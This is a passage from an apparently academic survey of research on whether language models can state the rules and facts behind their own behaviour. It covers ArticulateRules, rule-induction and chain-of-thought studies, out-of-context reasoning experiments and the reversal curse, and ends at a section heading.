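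*NeuroFaith* (2025) extends this comparison to sets of two-step factual questions, checking models' explanations against what researchers can identify in their activations. When the models answered correctly, the researchers found the right linking item, the equivalent of Texas, in the activations only 48% to 65% of the time. In the remaining cases, the model may have reached the answer by a shortcut, and an explanation that named the link would then describe a step the model had skipped. The method may also have missed links that were there. Explanations matched the activations better when the answer was correct and when the model was larger.

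## Classifying by a rule without being able to state it

Lindsey and colleagues could check Haiku's explanation of addition only because they had traced part of its computation, which is slow work and often fails. Researchers can check a model's explanation more easily if they pick a rule themselves, get the model to sort examples by it, and then ask the model what the rule is. Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024) built a dataset for this, called ArticulateRules, in *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?* They finished most of the work by June 2023, so GPT-4 is the newest model they tested.

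### Pinning down a rule

ArticulateRules has 29 kinds of rule for sorting short strings, normally five lower-case words or digits, into True and False. Some are as simple as "contains a digit", while others combine conditions, such as containing one of two given words but not both. The prompt contains dozens of labelled strings, a note that the pattern is very simple and explainable in plain English, and a new string for the model to label.

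Suppose the rule is "contains the word 'card'". Several other rules would label ordinary strings the same way. Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) point out in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* that the chance of a wrong rule fitting every example falls exponentially with the number of examples, provided that the wrong rule sometimes disagrees with the right one. If the two agree on a fraction q of strings, the wrong rule fits n random examples with probability qⁿ, which is about 0.1% for q = 0.9 and n = 64. But a rule that also accepts "CARD" agrees with the right one on every lower-case string, so q is 1 and no number of lower-case examples will exclude it.

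Sherburn and colleagues therefore altered the strings in 15 ways. They changed capitals, swapped in synonyms and translations, misspelled words, put spaces inside them, and added or removed words. One alteration replaces the string with an instruction to label it True. These four strings come from one of their prompts for the "card" rule:

| String | Label | A rival rule it excludes |
|---|---|---|
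| stick iron card differ foot | True | starts with "card" |
| cardinal unit many allow stand | False | contains the letters c-a-r-d |
| simple famous carte run truck | False | contains "card" in English or French |
| felt card continent | True | has "card" as its third word |

To test articulation, the researchers show the model labelled strings again and ask for the rule. In the multiple-choice version, the model picks between two statements, such as "contains the word 'card'" and "starts with the word 'card'". In the free-form version, it writes the rule itself. "One of the words is 'card'" would count as correct, but "contains 'card' and a noun" would not. A different rule would also count if it described the model's labels on both ordinary and altered strings. The researchers read hundreds of answers by hand and found no such case; all the wrong answers contradicted the examples.

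### From GPT-3 to GPT-4

The researchers first tested five models using only examples in the prompt. For each model, they chose the three kinds of rule it was best at classifying by. Ada, Babbage and Curie are smaller versions of GPT-3.

| Model | Labels, ordinary strings | Labels, altered strings | Multiple choice | Free-form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 95.8% | 82.2% | 51.0% | 0% |
| Babbage | 91.7% | 72.6% | 51.0% | 0% |
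| Curie | 93.8% | 76.1% | 43.8% | 1.0% |
| GPT-3 | 99.0% | 89.8% | 44.8% | 7.3% |
| GPT-4 | 100% | 93.1% | 100% | 71.9% |

Each free-form figure is based on 96 answers. Curie stated the rule correctly in one answer and GPT-3 in seven. The comparison between models is rough because their best rules may differ. Still, GPT-3 labelled altered strings almost as well as GPT-4 but could not pick the right rule out of two, so its difficulty was not just in putting a rule into words.

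GPT-3 had classified only 5 of the 29 kinds of rule with more than 90% accuracy, so the researchers fine-tuned it. After 300 examples, it passed 90% on 20 kinds. They kept ten kinds that it labelled perfectly and trained it further on altered strings until it scored above 90% on those too. Then they asked it to state the rules, 20 times for each kind, and it got none of the 200 right.

In the multiple-choice test, the fine-tuned model beat chance on six of the ten rules. On "does not start with the word W", it chose the correct statement only 8% of the time. Guessing would have given 50%, so its errors were not random. Sherburn and colleagues warn that a model might pick whichever statement most resembles the examples, which could produce scores like this.

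They also trained the model on correct explanations of nine rules and tested it on the tenth, repeating this for each of the ten rules. Free-form accuracy stayed at zero for seven rules and reached 5%, 15% and 40% for the other three. The model's answers often mentioned the right word but got the rest wrong. For the rule "ends with 'sharp'", it wrote that the input contains "sharp" and a noun. Similar training helped more with multiple choice, where the model beat chance on nine rules and passed 90% on four.

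The researchers suggest that fine-tuning may have added little more than a simple mapping from GPT-3's final activations to a label, which the model would be unable to describe. They did not test this explanation, but it would fit Atkinson and colleagues' hypothesis that a model's reports draw only on its early layers.

The score of zero out of 200 is weaker evidence than it looks that GPT-3 couldn't describe a rule it was using, for two reasons. First, GPT-3 may not have been following the intended rules very closely. When the researchers left one type of alteration out of training and then tested on it, the model scored above 90% on all ten rules for planted instructions, but on only six for inserted spaces and three for added formatting. It may have learned a mix of patterns that matches a rule like "contains the word 'card'" only on the alterations it was trained on. Second, the prompt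 still contained 32 labelled strings when GPT-3 was asked for the rule, and a person needs about 16 to work out even the hardest rule in the set. Any careful reader could have found the rule from the prompt alone, so GPT-3's failure suggests that it was bad at describing rules in general, including its own.

### Checking a stated rule against the model's own labels

*LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (Loo, Pavlick and Feiman, 2025) compared the rules GPT-4 stated with both the labels it gave and the correct rules. It used 112 rules from a 2016 experiment on people by Steven Piantadosi and colleagues, which classify objects that vary in size, colour and shape. Of these rules, 34 depend only on an object's own features, as in "circle or blue", while the other 78 can depend on the rest of the set, as in "the only blue circle in its set".

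GPT-4 was shown sets of one to five objects with their correct labels. After each set, it stated the rule it had inferred and labelled the next set. The researchers turned each stated rule into computer code and ran it on the same objects. The code's labels matched GPT-4's 96.3% of the time for the simpler rules and 95.5% of the time for a sample of the harder ones. Yet after the last set, GPT-4's stated rule was equivalent to the correct one for only 44.1% of the simpler rules and none of the harder ones.

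When the correct rule was "the only blue circle in its set", for example, GPT-4's final stated rule was "small blue circle", which fitted 98% of the labels it had seen. This is the wrong answer to the puzzle, but it could well be an accurate self-report, since GPT-4 nearly always labelled objects as its stated rules required. Piantadosi and colleagues had also asked their human volunteers to describe their rules, but found the descriptions much less specific than the rules the volunteers seemed to be following.

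Loo and colleagues conclude that GPT-4's labels and its stated rules most likely come from a common representation. But GPT-4 wrote the rule before the labels, so it could have made up a rule on the spot and then followed it. It also labelled less accurately when it had to state a rule (93.4% versus 98.7% on the simpler rules, over the last quarter of the objects), so it may have used a different method in each case.

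*Compositional Representations of Logic in Large Language Models* (2025), a preliminary report from Brown University, reversed the order by having a small Llama 3.1 model label an object before stating the rule. When the researchers switched the label the model had just given, the stated rule changed about 90% of the time. They also copied activations from one run into another, but for the two rules they report, they found no place where a single change would alter both the label and the stated rule. The small model was apparently inventing rules to justify its labels, but it was also poor at doing the two tasks together. Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 405B outperformed GPT-4 on a version of Loo and colleagues' test, but nobody has reported the same interventions on them.

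### Several rules for the same behaviour

Three sizes, three colours and three shapes make 27 kinds of object. A rule that depends only on an object's own features labels each kind True or False, which can be done in 2²⁷ ways, or about 134 million. After a model has seen labels for 20 kinds, 2⁷ (128) of those ways still fit the labels. The model has to settle on one, which may not be the one the researcher had in mind.

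More labels can narrow this down only up to a point. When the correct rule was "not a circle", GPT-4 stated "triangle or rectangle". There were only three shapes, so the two rules agree on every possible object, and Loo and colleagues rightly counted the answer as correct. No test with these objects could show which rule GPT-4 was using, if it was using either. Adding a star would distinguish them, and evidence from the activations might too. So a stated rule that matches a model's labels accurately describes its behaviour, but the match does not establish what process produced the labels. Quine raised the same kind of objection to Chomsky.

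Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, found that stronger models produced many unexpected rules. They gave OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 480 puzzles. Each puzzle demonstrates a hidden rule by showing how it transforms a few grids of coloured cells, and the solver has to state the rule and apply it to a new grid. In the text version, a number stands for each colour. In one puzzle, the intended rule is to return the colour in the middle. Claude's rule was to list the numbers that occur least often and return the second smallest, which happened to give the right answer. In another, the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to sort the objects by size, break ties by colour number, and remove the first two. This fits all the demonstrations but gave the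 wrong result on the new grid.

About 27% of o3's correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% for people, who had seen the puzzles as pictures. But in over 90% of the cases that Beger and colleagues examined, o3's stated rule would produce the grid it gave. A marker who accepts only the intended rule would therefore record many accurate reports as failures. But the reports may describe single attempts more than a consistent approach. When they ran 48 of the puzzles three times, the stated rule fell into the same category (intended, unintended or incorrect) in all three runs only about 55% of the time.

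A model can also state the intended rule for more puzzles than it solves. When o3 worked from pictures, it stated the rule for 40.0% of the puzzles and produced the correct grid for 29.2%.

### Newer models

No one appears to have published ArticulateRules results for a model from 2025 or 2026. On related tests, the result depends largely on whether the examples are in the prompt. When they are, recent models can usually state a rule that fits their own answers, as o3 and the others did. They are much worse at judging whether the rule is correct. In *Can LLMs Play the Game of Science?*, Louapre (2026) had 12 models play a card game in which they discover a hidden rule by trying cards. All the models were overconfident, and rules they gave 80% confidence were often correct only about 20% of the time. Louapre's marking was generous, because it accepted any rule that would allow the same cards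 from that point on. For example, if the hidden rule is "same colour as the previous card" and the first card is red, "red cards only" counts as correct.

Stating a rule also doesn't guarantee that a model can answer other questions about its decisions. Mayne reports in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* that models cannot reliably describe a change to the input that would have reversed their answer, which a model that knows its rule should be able to do.

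Fine-tuned models, at least small ones, do worse. *LLMs struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning*, a study from early 2026, trained Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b on several tasks, including an invented board game. Each player has one piece on a four-by-four grid and can capture only when moving from certain "hot" squares. Both models learned to play well. When asked for the rules in a separate conversation, with no examples to reread, Llama made up wrong ones. Letting the models reason in writing during training did not teach them to state the rules, and gpt-oss-20b kept answering that it did not know them.

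The game has only 480 positions, so a model could have memorised a good move for each without representing the capture rule. The researchers note that the models learned their tasks very narrowly. It is also unclear how far the result extends to large models or to simpler rules, since models have correctly stated some functions they learned through fine-tuning.

### What a correct or incorrect statement proves

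GPT-4 could have worked out the "card" rule from the examples without using any information about how it labels strings. Sherburn and colleagues acknowledge that their test cannot distinguish this from introspection. A model can also guess a rule without seeing examples. In another task from *LLMs struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning*, a model had to look up two numbers in a table, add them, and look up the colour that matched the total. The instructions did not mention adding. After training, the model often stated the rule correctly, but it had guessed the same rule about as often before training, so its correct answers are weak evidence of self-knowledge.

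A method from Spangher and colleagues could supply a stricter comparison. One model labels texts according to an instruction, and a second model sees only the texts and labels and tries to reconstruct the instruction. The first model then applies the original and reconstructed instructions to new texts, and the researchers measure how well the two sets of labels agree. They did not ask the first model to describe its own rule, but a further study could. If its description predicted its labels no better than the second model's did, the comparison would provide no evidence of privileged access. The new texts would have to include some to which plausible rules give different labels, because otherwise both models could succeed by guessing the obvious rule.

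The same experiments give a reason to be careful in interpreting a model's failure to state its rule. Across about 1,200 concepts, the second model could recover local patterns, such as whether a joke ends with a surprise, but it did badly on concepts such as "comic voice". The researchers' projections suggest that larger models will not close this gap. Most of the concepts that models struggle to pass on are not just noise, since people agree moderately or strongly on how to label 76% of them. A model that labels jokes by comic voice but can't define it may have no special difficulty in describing itself, because another model given all of its labels could not define it either.

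## Patterns learned from examples, and the effect of putting them into words

When a model labels strings or jokes by following the examples in its prompt, it may pick up the pattern without writing it down. Psychologists call this ability implicit learning in people, and they test it in two ways. They ask people who have learned a pattern how they made their decisions, or they have people reason in words first and check whether they perform worse. Researchers have used both tests on language models.

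### Three invented languages

In *Implicit In-Context Learning*, Ma and Xu (2025) gave two OpenAI models three artificial-language tasks that psychologists had designed for people. One model, GPT-4o, answers immediately, while the other, o3-mini, reasons in writing first.

The first task, from a 2016 experiment by Kathryn Schuler and colleagues, concerns plurals. The model reads short stories about people who buy, lose and share things with invented names. Some of these nouns form their plural with -ka (one mawg, two mawgka), and each of the others has its own ending (one daygin, two dayginpo). Five of the nine nouns take -ka in one version of the language, and three do in the other. The -ka nouns are the most common, so -ka appears on 75.5% of the plurals in the first version and 59.2% in the second. The model then supplies plurals for six new nouns, such as norg. There is no right answer,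 and the researchers count how often the model uses -ka.

Ma and Xu ran each model 15 times on each version. After the test, they asked the model how it had decided and what patterns it had observed.

| Learner | Use of -ka, five regular nouns | Use of -ka, three regular nouns | Runs that named -ka as the regular ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 65.0% | 51.7% | – |
| Children | 91.7% | 16.9% | – |
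| o3-mini | 75.6% | 56.7% | 10 of 15, then 7 of 15 |
| GPT-4o | 41.7% | 5.0% | 0 of 15, then 0 of 15 |

Adults and o3-mini used -ka roughly as often as they had encountered it, while GPT-4o used it much less. GPT-4o detected that some ending was regular in 6 runs of the first version and 2 of the second, but it never identified the right one.

Use of -ka and awareness of it largely increased together, so this is weak evidence of a gap between behaviour and awareness. The model that used -ka more also named it more, and in the three-noun version, the o3-mini runs that recognised the pattern tended to use -ka more (a correlation of 0.66). GPT-4o's results in the first version do hint at a gap. A model that chose evenly among that version's five endings would use -ka 20% of the time, and GPT-4o used it twice as often without once singling it out. But some of its runs named both -ka and -po as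 regular, so they could report part of what they had picked up. The questions also came at the end of the same conversation, where either model could reread the stories and its own answers.

In the second task, the model judges four-word sentences. In one version of the language, "alt" goes before any of six words such as "deech", and "erd" goes before any of six others such as "hift", so "alt deech erd hift" is correct and "alt hift erd deech" is not. People learned the word order almost at once but took longer to learn which words went with "alt" and which with "erd". The models never accepted an incorrect sentence, but they rejected many correct ones. GPT-4o accepted about 60% of the correct sentences, and o3-mini accepted hardly any. In many runs, o3-mini wrote that it had accepted only sentences that matched an example, which was accurate.

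GPT-4o's result is harder to interpret. The model could describe the two kinds of word but could not state which words belonged with "alt", even though it had rejected every sentence whose only error was a wrong pairing. It may just have accepted pairs it had seen and rejected pairs it had not, much as Reber's volunteers probably relied on familiar letter pairs. If so, it never learned the grouping that Ma and Xu asked about.

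The third task used letter strings from two artificial grammars, one simpler than the other, with feedback after each of 120 judgements. Ma and Xu then asked seven narrow questions, such as which letters tend to come first or to follow an X. Both models improved with practice, and they did better on the simpler grammar, both in judging strings and in answering the questions.

### Accuracy with and without written reasoning

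In 1976 Reber reported that telling volunteers to look for the rules of an artificial grammar made them worse at recognising its strings. Some later studies agreed and others did not. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, predicted that chain of thought would also make language models worse at this task, because reasoning in words would capture such a grammar poorly for both models and people. They generated 100 grammars and 4,400 problems. In each problem the model saw 15 strings from one grammar and judged whether a new string fitted it. Half the new strings did, and the other half had one letter replaced.

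GPT-4o was right 87.5% of the time when it answered directly and 64.4% when it reasoned first, where guessing would give 50%. Six of the other seven models tested both ways also got worse, by 1.8 to 8.8 points. The exception was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 65.9% directly and 67.7% with reasoning. The largest difference was between GPT-4o answering directly and o1-preview, an early reasoning model that scored 36.3 points lower. Reasoning may not account for all of that difference, because the two models are different.

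Chain of thought made models worse at only some of the tasks where verbal thinking makes people worse. Vision models became worse at recognising faces when they reasoned first, as people do when they describe a face in words. On three other such tasks, chain of thought did not lower models' performance, and it made them better at spotting logical inconsistencies.

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of CoT*, found a similar loss on a much wider range of patterns. They gave 16 models problems from nine data sets, including grids of symbols, lists of numbers, and translation into invented languages. Each problem shows several inputs with their outputs, but no reasoning, and asks for the output of a new input. Direct answers were about 5 points more accurate on average than answers after chain of thought. The gap ranged from about 2.5 points on one set of grid puzzles to nearly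 10 on a set of puzzles with rows of symbols. A few models did better with reasoning on particular data sets. In the two data sets where the researchers varied the number of examples, the gap widened as the number increased.

### Right answers with wrong rules

One of the number-list problems shows that a model can answer correctly while stating a rule that gives a different answer. In each example, the output is everything after the first zero in the input, so [20, 89, 0, 53, 73] becomes [53, 73]. The new input was [18, 91, 89, 21, 0, 53, 40, 93]. Llama 3.1 405B wrote that the function finds numbers greater than the one that follows, and it wrote a matching program. That program outputs [89, 21, 53, 40], but the model's own answer was [53, 40, 93], which is correct, so the model did not reach it by following its stated rule.

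To see where chain of thought fails, Zheng and colleagues tested its two stages in separate prompts. In one, six models had to find the rule from the examples. In the other, they received the correct rule and had to apply it. On both data sets used, the models were worse at finding rules than at applying them.

The second of these data sets, MiniSCAN, has invented words of two kinds. Some translate directly, so "synieusk" becomes "flauw". Others are instructions, such as "glaently", which means that the part before it appears three times, and "thrioks", which swaps the parts on either side of it. With chain of thought, the models answered 16.65% of the problems correctly, but they found the right rules and applied them correctly on only 5.32%. So at least two thirds of their correct answers came on problems where they had failed to find the right rules or to apply them correctly.

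The 5.32% comes from separate prompts, which makes this comparison less direct. A model might have worked out the right rule while solving the problem and then missed it when asked for the rule alone. A model can also answer correctly with a partly correct rule. In one problem, Qwen2.5-72B wrote that "thrioks" translates as "flauw", when it actually means a swap. Under its rules the output should have contained "flauw", but the model left it out and got the right answer. The input repeated a single ordinary word, so swapping the parts made no difference and the model only had to get the number of repetitions right. On the number lists, by contrast, the models overall passed both stages about as often as they answered correctly.

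Zheng and colleagues then looked only at problems a model had solved with chain of thought. Among these, cases where its stated rule was wrong but its direct answer was right outnumbered the reverse by 7.5 to 1 on the lists and 3.6 to 1 on MiniSCAN. They conclude that a model reasoning in words still draws on the unspoken process behind its direct answers, and that this process often leads it to the right answer despite a bad rule. The ratios probably overstate the case. A list rule counted as correct only if it worked on all the available inputs, while a direct answer had to be right just once. A correct direct answer also doesn't prove that the model used the same process when it reasoned. The Llama example is better evidence because the rule and the answer contradict each other within the same response.

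### Distance, disturbance or poor reasoning

Putting a pattern into words might disrupt a model's unspoken skill at applying it. A simpler possibility is that the added text hurts performance, whatever it contains, by separating the answer from the examples. A model that answers directly continues an unbroken run of examples, while one that reasons first puts hundreds of tokens between the examples and its answer.

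Zheng and colleagues tested this by replacing the reasoning with filler. Before answering, the models had to recite one to eight Shakespeare sonnets or count down from as high as 400. Accuracy generally fell as the filler got longer, although the filler was unrelated to the task. In a second test, accuracy recovered substantially when the researchers placed a model's written reasoning, without its conclusion, before the examples, so that the answer again came right after the examples.

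So distance matters, but the content of the reasoning must also do some harm. On two data sets, models did better after filler than after their own reasoning, even when the filler was longer. Models were also less accurate with reasoning than without it, even when the reasoning came before the examples.

A model may also do worse because it writes down a wrong rule and follows it, as it might follow a wrong hint from a user, even if its underlying skill is undisturbed. *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (Jin, Luo and colleagues, 2025) supports this third explanation. Jin and colleagues showed eight models short records of chess, poker, dice and blackjack games with unusual hidden rules, and asked for the rules. On one of the chess rules, models without built-in reasoning were right 55% to 65% of the time, and their reasoning counterparts less than 25%. The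 stated rule was the answer, so the task involved no unspoken performance that words could disturb. Jin and colleagues traced the failures to poor reasoning, in which the models pursued irrelevant questions, made mistakes in answering them, or stopped too early or too late. Giving the reasoning more structure improved accuracy without retraining. The comparison is not entirely fair, though, because some of the reasoning models were much smaller. For example, it set a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 32 billion weights against DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion.

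Two other results fit better with an unspoken skill. *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (2026) tested GPT-4o on mappings that work in both directions, so that if 3 goes to 7, then 7 goes to 3. When this pattern was strong, the model's next-token probabilities put 98.7% on the right answer, but when it reasoned step by step, it missed the pattern and guessed. The experiment used one prompt and few examples, and the paper calls the result suggestive. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) built on Liu and colleagues' finding and tested whether reasoning would also weaken learned associations between social groups and traits. Reasoning weakened them by up to 91% in some settings, but the experiments also found limits to the comparison with artificial grammars.

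On balance, distance and wrong rules are the better-supported explanations. The contradictory answers show that a model can solve a problem without using the rule it states, but not that stating a rule damages the process it does use. The cause is least certain for artificial grammars, where GPT-4o lost 23 points, because Zheng and colleagues left them out of their filler tests.

### Reasoning models since 2025

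Zheng and colleagues also compared three early reasoning models with four ordinary models that answered directly. On three data sets, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 averaged 26.8% and the ordinary model DeepSeek-V3 averaged 26.5%. The other two reasoning models, o1-mini and QwQ-32B, did worse than all the ordinary models. The reasoning models wrote about 40 times as many tokens as the ordinary ones.

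More recent results mostly favour reasoning. *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest ones, using records of rock-paper-scissors games between two simulated players. Some players chose at random with fixed odds, while others followed a rule based on earlier moves, usually the opponent's last one. In one test, the model saw the true record so far and predicted the next move. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was right 52.5% of the time without reasoning and 93.3% with it, compared with about 33% for guessing. The test compared the same model with and without reasoning, which Liu and colleagues could not do with o1-preview.

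Models' ability to name a player's strategy did not always match their ability to follow it. Without reasoning, DeepSeek predicted the right move only 66.7% of the time even when it had named the player correctly. When models continued a game themselves, several followed the true rule more often than chance even after naming the wrong player. Wang and colleagues note that the wrong player often had a similar rule, so these models may have been partly right about the strategy rather than unable to report it.

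*CL-bench* (2026) found that GPT-5.1 generally learned more from new material in its prompt when it reasoned for longer, though the benefit was limited. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) found that reasoning models did better than ordinary ones of similar size when the examples included worked reasoning, which Zheng and colleagues' examples lacked. Reasoning still lowers some scores. In *SyntaxBench* (2026), which tests operations on individual characters, Qwen3.6-27B scored 0.899 without reasoning and 0.819 with it after one example, while reasoning made no difference to Gemma4-31B. The paper attributes the drop to variation in answer format on tasks that the models could already do, which would have little to do with unspoken knowledge.

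*IMPLICITMEMBENCH* (Qin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models keep to a newly learned habit after a distraction. In one task, a model learns that a file command takes the destination before the source, then has to use the command after 10 to 15 turns of misleading conversation. The best of the 17 models, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, scored 65.3% across all the tasks, so reasoning evidently doesn't prevent a model from doing comparatively well. But in tasks like this one the model is told the rule at the start and isn't asked to state it afterwards, so the benchmark measures persistence more than unspoken knowledge.

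Chain of thought therefore no longer generally lowers accuracy, though it still can for particular models and tasks. No one appears to have repeated the artificial-grammar comparison with a 2026 model. Rock-paper-scissors rules are short and easy to put into words, so reasoning might help there but still lower accuracy on a grammar that takes a diagram to describe.

### Acting on a pattern and stating it in 2026

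Models apply patterns better than they state them, whether or not reasoning first makes them less accurate. Zheng, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *HERO'S JOURNEY*, built text adventures in which, for instance, a guardian's class and role determine which weapon defeats it. The model reads accounts of earlier quests that contain enough information to identify the rule. People outperformed the strongest model by 13% on completing the quests efficiently and by 30% on stating the rule. The models, which included GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash, may sometimes have succeeded by copying from the accounts without working out any rule. *Multimodal In-Context Learning with Explicit Rule Induction* (2026) found that applying and stating rules were more closely linked on tasks with images, where models that stated more accurate rules also gave more correct answers.

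Stating a pattern can also require more than continuing it. In *Elicitation Matters* (2026), a model predicted numbers that rose along a line but labelled the trend as decreasing. It could have produced each number from the neighbouring points, whereas the label depends on all the points together.

In *Beyond Prediction*, Liu, Wan and Liu (2026) ruled out another explanation for why models state wrong rules, that the examples fit several rules equally well. Their rules combined conditions on a few attributes, each of which could be low, medium or high. They gave four older open models 100 or 200 labelled examples, enough to exclude every rule but one. The models often labelled new examples accurately but stated the whole rule poorly, adding irrelevant attributes or allowing too many levels of an attribute. Part of this gap comes from the scoring, which fails a rule that is wrong in a few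 rare cases even if it would label most examples correctly. Having the models reason first did not reliably help. Training them to state rules and predict labels together substantially improved their stated rules, even for rules that combined conditions in ways absent from the training, without making their predictions worse.

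## Facts pieced together from training data

The Llama model fine-tuned to play an invented board game could not state the game's rules, but other fine-tuned models have correctly stated facts that did not appear in any of their training documents.

### Out-of-context reasoning

Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs*, uses the term out-of-context reasoning for cases where a model reaches a conclusion that takes real reasoning, but none of that reasoning appears in the prompt or in the model's output. For example, someone might ask a model who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born, and tell it to answer at once. If it replies "Camilo José Cela", it has presumably combined the fact that Swift was born in 1989 with the fact that Cela won that year. Researchers often can't rule out that a model memorised such an answer, so they look for questions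 where memorisation seems very unlikely.

In the inductive form, the model draws its conclusion from many training documents, each of which contains only a little of the evidence. Johannes Treutlein, Dami Choi and colleagues defined this form in *Connecting the Dots* (2024). They start with a hidden state z, such as "City 50337 is Paris", and generate two sets of texts from it:

z → training documents d₁, d₂, …, dₙ

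z → test questions Q

The questions look nothing like the training documents, and a model can answer them well only if it has worked out z. It has to answer without a chain of thought and with no training documents in the prompt. Evans suggests that some of the reasoning may happen during training, as the model finds a compact way to predict the documents.

### City 50337

Treutlein and colleagues replaced the names of Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos with random five-digit numbers and wrote about 5,000 training documents for each city. The documents give distances or compass directions between the numbered city and known cities, but none names the numbered city. One document gives the distance from City 50337 to Sydney as 16,900 km. That places the city on a circle around Sydney, and further distances narrow it down to one spot. The researchers shifted each distance by up to 200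 km and used only known cities at least 2,000 km away.

Researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 ten times, with new code numbers each time, and then asked the models which city each number stood for. Excluding refusals, the models named the correct city 56% of the time on average. They could also use what they had learned to pick a common local food. Given five options, with the wrong ones taken from nearby countries, they gave the right answer an average probability of 57%.

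A model might answer "Paris" about any unknown city because Paris is famous. The researchers therefore used a baseline that measures how often a model gives the correct city for one code number when asked about any of the five. A model that always answered "Paris" would score 20% on both the test and the baseline. The models scored 56% on the test, well above the baseline, which can't average more than 20% because a model's probabilities for five different cities can't add up to more than 100%.

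A city's fame still influenced the models' answers. When the hidden city was Ankara, the models mistook it for Istanbul, even when the researchers included distances to nearby Turkish cities. The main experiment therefore used only large, well-known cities, so its success rate probably doesn't apply to smaller ones. The researchers also gave the models a hint by stating in every prompt that the numbers encoded real cities.

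Without fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 did no better than the baseline when it had up to 200 of the documents in its prompt. The fine-tuned models therefore probably learned which city it was during training, rather than recalling a few memorised distances and working out the city when asked.

### Functions, mixtures and coins

In another task, GPT-3.5 models learned 19 simple functions, each with a random six-letter name, from short Python programs that print one output for one input. When asked to define the functions in code, the models could state most of the simpler ones. In a separate run they correctly defined x + 883, which they are unlikely to have seen often before. They struggled with functions that both multiply and add, such as 3x + 2. Results also differed widely between similar functions. The models defined x − 1 correctly about 65% of the time but never defined x + 5 correctly. They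 often answered x + 1, x + 2 or x + 3 instead, so they could report the kind of function but not the constant. Treutlein and colleagues could not explain the difference and thought some of it might be noise.

The gap was wider when the functions had no names. For each model, the researchers picked two of five functions, such as x − 1 and 3x. Each training document showed three input-output pairs from one of the two, without indicating which. The models learned to predict the outputs almost perfectly, but they did poorly, though better than the baseline, at picking the two functions from a list of all five. The scoring was strict, since a model that identified only one function got no credit. A name may also help by giving the model something to associate its knowledge with, and here it had only the format of the prompts.

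The coin task shows how a report can look wrong because researchers compare it with the training data instead of the model's behaviour. Each document recorded one flip of a named coin. Half the models saw coins that landed on one side 70% of the time, and the other half saw coins that did so 80% of the time. Telling these apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips, so a small group of documents isn't enough. When asked whether the bias was 0.7 or 0.8, every model preferred 0.8, so the answers alone didn't reveal which coins a model had seen. But the models trained on 0.8 preferred it more strongly, and the researchers could tell which coins a model had seen from its probabilities for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all 8 GPT-4 models.

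The models had also learned a stronger bias than their training data showed. When they predicted flips of a coin with a bias of 0.7, they gave the more likely side a probability of about 0.82. If such a model answers "0.8", it is wrong about the coin but fairly accurate about its own predictions. Treutlein and colleagues therefore rescored the models' free-form answers against the biases they had learned. GPT-4's score rose and GPT-3.5's fell, so it remains unclear whether the models were describing the coins or their own predictions.

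These results come from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old. The researchers tested GPT-4 on four tasks, not including the named functions, and it answered the test questions better than GPT-3.5 on all four. On three of them, it was no better than GPT-3.5 at the training task itself, so its advantage there was in using and reporting what it had learned.

### Facts that work in only one direction

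A fine-tuned model may also fail to report a fact that its training documents state outright. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne". The model gave the right name 96.7% of the time when prompted with the description, but the right description 0.1% of the time when prompted with the name. For facts learned with the name first, it scored 50.0% in the original order and 0.0% in reverse.

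In the coin task, the models' probabilities contained information that their answers did not show. Here, even the probabilities showed no sign of the fact. When GPT-3 had learned about a person from text that put the name before the description, and was then given the description, it assigned the correct name no higher a probability than a random name from the training data. But models can easily reverse a fact that is in the prompt.

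Berglund and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-4's knowledge of real people. The model could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. They suspect that texts seldom mention the parent first, but they could not check GPT-4's training data.

Later work attributes the failure to word order. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) tested word order separately from the model's understanding of inverse relations, such as "parent of" and "child of", and found that a lack of understanding was not the cause. Models trained on facts in both orders did almost equally well in both directions. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves, for a simplified model, that training on "A is B" strengthens the weights that lead from A to B but leaves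 those from B to A at zero, so the right answer to the reversed question scores no higher than any wrong one.

Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found that Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, still scored near 0% on reversed questions after ordinary training. Its training data had given many other facts in both orders. Accuracy on invented celebrities rose to 45.0% when they hid parts of a sentence and trained the model to restore them, but fell to zero if the model never had to restore the item that came first in the original fact. Even the successful models seemed to store each fact twice. In their activations, a fact and its reverse were far apart, and a simple classifier could not distinguish the step between them from the step to an unrelated fact.

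The models in *Connecting the Dots* did not have this problem with functions. They had seen only inputs followed by outputs, but they could often work backwards from an output to an input. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that the models used an existing ability to invert functions. Once a model has connected a name to "subtract 1", it can calculate that an output of −76 came from an input of −75. No calculation leads from Uriah Hawthorne to *Abyssal Melodies*, so the model needs a stored link in that direction.

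### Newer models

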